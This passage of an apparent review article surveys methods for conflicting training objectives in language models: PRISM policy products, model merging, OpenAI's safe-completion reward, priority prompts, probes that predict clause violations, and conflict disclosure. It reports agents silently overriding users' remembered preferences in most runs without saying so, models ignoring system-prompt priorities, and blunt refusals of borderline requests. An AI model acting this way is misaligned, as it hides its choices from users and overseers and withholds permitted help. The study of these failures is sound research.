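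| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20.2% | Two |
| Longer answers | −0.16 | 22.6% | One |
| Shorter answers | 0.16 | 77.4% | None |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18.1% | None |
| Instruction-following | 0.88 | 16.4% | None |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19.2% | None |

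The predictions worked fairly well for the first five rows, which use human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset. They failed for the last three, which use GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. In those three rows, the correlations were high, but the second objective got worse at every weight.

Much of the apparent conflict seems to have come from how the models wrote. The UltraFeedback models produced very long, repetitive answers, up to about 970 words on average. When the researchers limited repetition during generation, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The answers may have improved, or the scoring model may give repetitive text lower scores. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

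The result for coherence suggests that training for coherence needn't make answers less helpful. But a dataset with a low overall conflict rate can still contain severe conflicts on a few questions. If 2.7% of pairs conflict, they could all involve questions like the Moon example, where the objectives favour opposite answers. Developers worried about blended answers should look at the conflicting pairs as well as the overall rate.

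### Combining policies

Liang and colleagues argue that adding rewards forces them to compete within the same training step. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy for answers that do badly on any of them. All the policies share one network and differ mainly in a learned prefix placed with the prompt. For two rewards, the combined policy is

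π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ · π₂(y)^α₂ / π₋(y)^γ

where π₋ is the negative policy and α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1. Developers can change the weights after training.

With PRISM, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 gave correct, properly formatted answers 28.4% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The best method that combined rewards reached 9.6%. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the difference was much smaller, 28.6% against 27.5%. In a test with software tools, raising the weight of one reward at a time from 0.25 to 0.55 gave the best result on the corresponding measure in each case.

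The combined policy is a product rather than a mixture, despite the paper's title, so it can favour answers that no single policy gives often. The negative policy could make this worse. A fails completely on agreement and D on accuracy, while B does moderately well on both. A policy trained to produce failures would therefore mostly give A and D, and dividing by its probabilities would favour B. If it gave A and D 48% of the time each and B 4%, then with γ at 0.05 and equal positive weights, B's share in the main product example would rise from 44% to 48%. A separate reward for coherence might prevent this, because B would then also fail on one of the rewards.

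The experiments didn't test this problem, because an answer can be both correct and in the right format. Combining policies works best when the goals are compatible. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives an example in which a user wants to scan files for credit card numbers. The part of the model trained for helpfulness wrote a clear script that displayed the numbers on the screen, while the part trained for honesty recorded only where the files were. Weighting the two parts equally combined the first's clearer presentation with the second's better grounding. The two parts diverged on a question about a football president's view of a player's contract, where one speculated about the player's future and the other kept to the supplied passage.

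### Merging models

An earlier approach was to average the models' parameters. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained one model for each of six preferences, arranged in three opposing pairs:

- answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student
- concise or detailed answers
- a friendly or an unfriendly tone

One study merged three models for each user, choosing one from each of three pairs with opposing preferences. It compared the result with a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences stated in the prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, merging had the highest average win rate of the six methods tested, at 55.2%, compared with 52.5% for the single model. With human judges, the single model had the higher win rate, at 58.7% compared with 55.3% for merging. Stating the preferences in the prompt without extra training won only 44.7% of human comparisons.

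Merging makes it easier to add new styles. When the researchers added two, they had to train only two more models, while the single model needed retraining on 16 combinations. But they never merged models trained for opposite styles. A user could ask for concise, friendly answers for a child, but not for answers that were both concise and detailed. The experiment therefore shows that merging can combine different preferences, but provides little evidence about opposite ones.

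Later work suggests that models with opposite preferences are the hardest to merge. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) tested all pairs of 70 image models and found that merging helped when training had changed their parameters in similar directions, but failed when the changes conflicted. *VC-Soup* (2026) reduces such conflicts by training each model only on examples that are consistent across several values. This makes the models easier to merge, but may also remove the examples that could teach a model to handle a real conflict.

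Merging can approximate a model trained at weights that developers haven't used. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Tsoi and Dönmez compared merged models with models trained directly at the same weights. The average gap in scores from the directly trained models was 1.14 for merging and 1.69 for using the nearest of six trained models. Merging did poorly when helpfulness had a weight of 0.9, and neither method reliably matched direct training. Developers therefore need to test a merged model at the weights they plan to use.

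### Rewarding a safe partial answer

Sometimes the better solution is to change the objectives. OpenAI did this for requests that could be either legitimate or dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a request for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered in full. It refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. Both replies were clear choices between complying and refusing, but a small change in wording determined which one the user got.

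Safe-completion training adds a third option: a useful answer without the dangerous details. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples of full answers, safe partial answers, and refusals that offer alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal. With invented scores, the reward works like this:

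| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal followed by the instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | **0.6** |

The contradictory reply in the third row scores zero because it still contains the dangerous instructions. But multiplying the rewards doesn't always prevent blends. In the Moon example, A and D would both score zero and B would score 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The method works for dangerous requests because a coherent partial answer exists and earns credit for helpfulness.

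The same idea could help with the Moon question if developers replaced the reward for agreement with a reward for addressing the user's doubts. An answer that affirmed the landing and explained the evidence might then score 1 for accuracy and 0.6 for addressing the doubts. Its product would be 0.6, higher than B's 0.49 even if B still scored 0.7 on both.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training in two ways. They trained two otherwise matched models, one with the old refusal training and one with the new method, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour:

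| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many other ways. Automated graders found a similar pattern on about 9,000 prompts. In the matched pair, the new method made safe replies to malicious requests more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illegal activities, though its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful overall. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

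The researchers didn't count replies that refused and complied at once, so any reduction in such replies is inferred from the reward. A weighted sum can also lead to a coherent partial answer when one exists. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused a request for explicit content. One trained with equal weights also refused, but offered to write a milder romantic scene.

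### Stating a priority in the prompt

Developers who can't retrain a model can tell it which instruction takes priority, but this works only some of the time. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models and found that they didn't reliably put the system prompt ahead of the user, even in simple conflicts over formatting. The models favoured certain kinds of instruction regardless of which one had been given priority. Better prompts and fine-tuning helped modestly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o followed the designated priority only 63.8% of the time, even when the prompt emphasised it.

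Telling a model which value to prioritise is unreliable too. In *Geometry of Values* (2026), GPT-5-mini chose justice over autonomy in about 70% of dilemmas when it had no instructions, and a prompt that ranked autonomy first could reverse this preference. But when the prompt ranked honesty above justice, the share of honest choices fell from 64.5% to 61.8%. Two small Llama models chose almost at random and often picked whichever option came first.

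Developers may be able to predict some of these failures. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) gave models requests that put two values in conflict and a clause stating which had priority. They trained probes on activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the reply would violate that clause. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5, the probes scored between 0.79 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while a classifier using only the text scored about 0.7. A developer could use such a probe to flag a risky prompt before the model answers.

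Che and Wu also steered one of the models towards each value in turn. On a scale from −100 to 100, results for the two directions differed by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 3.2 for random directions. Stronger steering lowered the answers' coherence score, which included self-consistency. Pushing a model harder towards one value could therefore cause the kind of incoherence that the priority was meant to prevent.

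### Asking the model to disclose the conflict

A prompt can instead ask the model to point out the conflict. This would turn many potential blends into qualified answers, but models don't always comply. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a prompt told the model to describe any disagreement between two documents before answering. One document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The model answered 1989 and didn't mention the disagreement. Steering its activations made it give both dates and explain that the documents alone couldn't settle the question, though the user still doesn't learn which date is right. Steering also revealed the conflict in other cases where the prompt had failed, but the full test used only one small model.

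Asking for written reasoning isn't enough either. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini and two open models noted conflicts much more often in their reasoning than in the explanations they gave users. Changing how the prompt presents the two sides can make separate answers more common, as in the persona experiment. However, Lee and colleagues don't recommend this as a remedy, because the answer may still favour one side.

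Disclosing a conflict between instructions also doesn't determine which one the model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), models flagged or hedged a conflict in only 0.14% to 2.92% of replies, and could then follow either instruction. When Qwen 3 models flagged the conflict, they followed the earlier instruction about 20 percentage points more often than when they didn't. This is a correlation, but it suggests that developers should measure disclosure and the final choice separately.

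The problem is worse for agents, which act by calling software tools. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studied conflicts between a user's remembered preferences and an agent's instructions for a task. The agents mentioned the conflict in 5.1% of 1,383 runs, stopped to ask in 5.9%, and disclosed nothing in the rest. When they resolved the conflict by calling a tool, 98.8% of the runs contained no accompanying text where the user could read about it. In a few of the other runs, the agent added a note after the required data about the preference it had overridden. Such a note helps a person but could break a program that expects only data. A separate field for conflicts would let the agent report them without changing the rest of the output.
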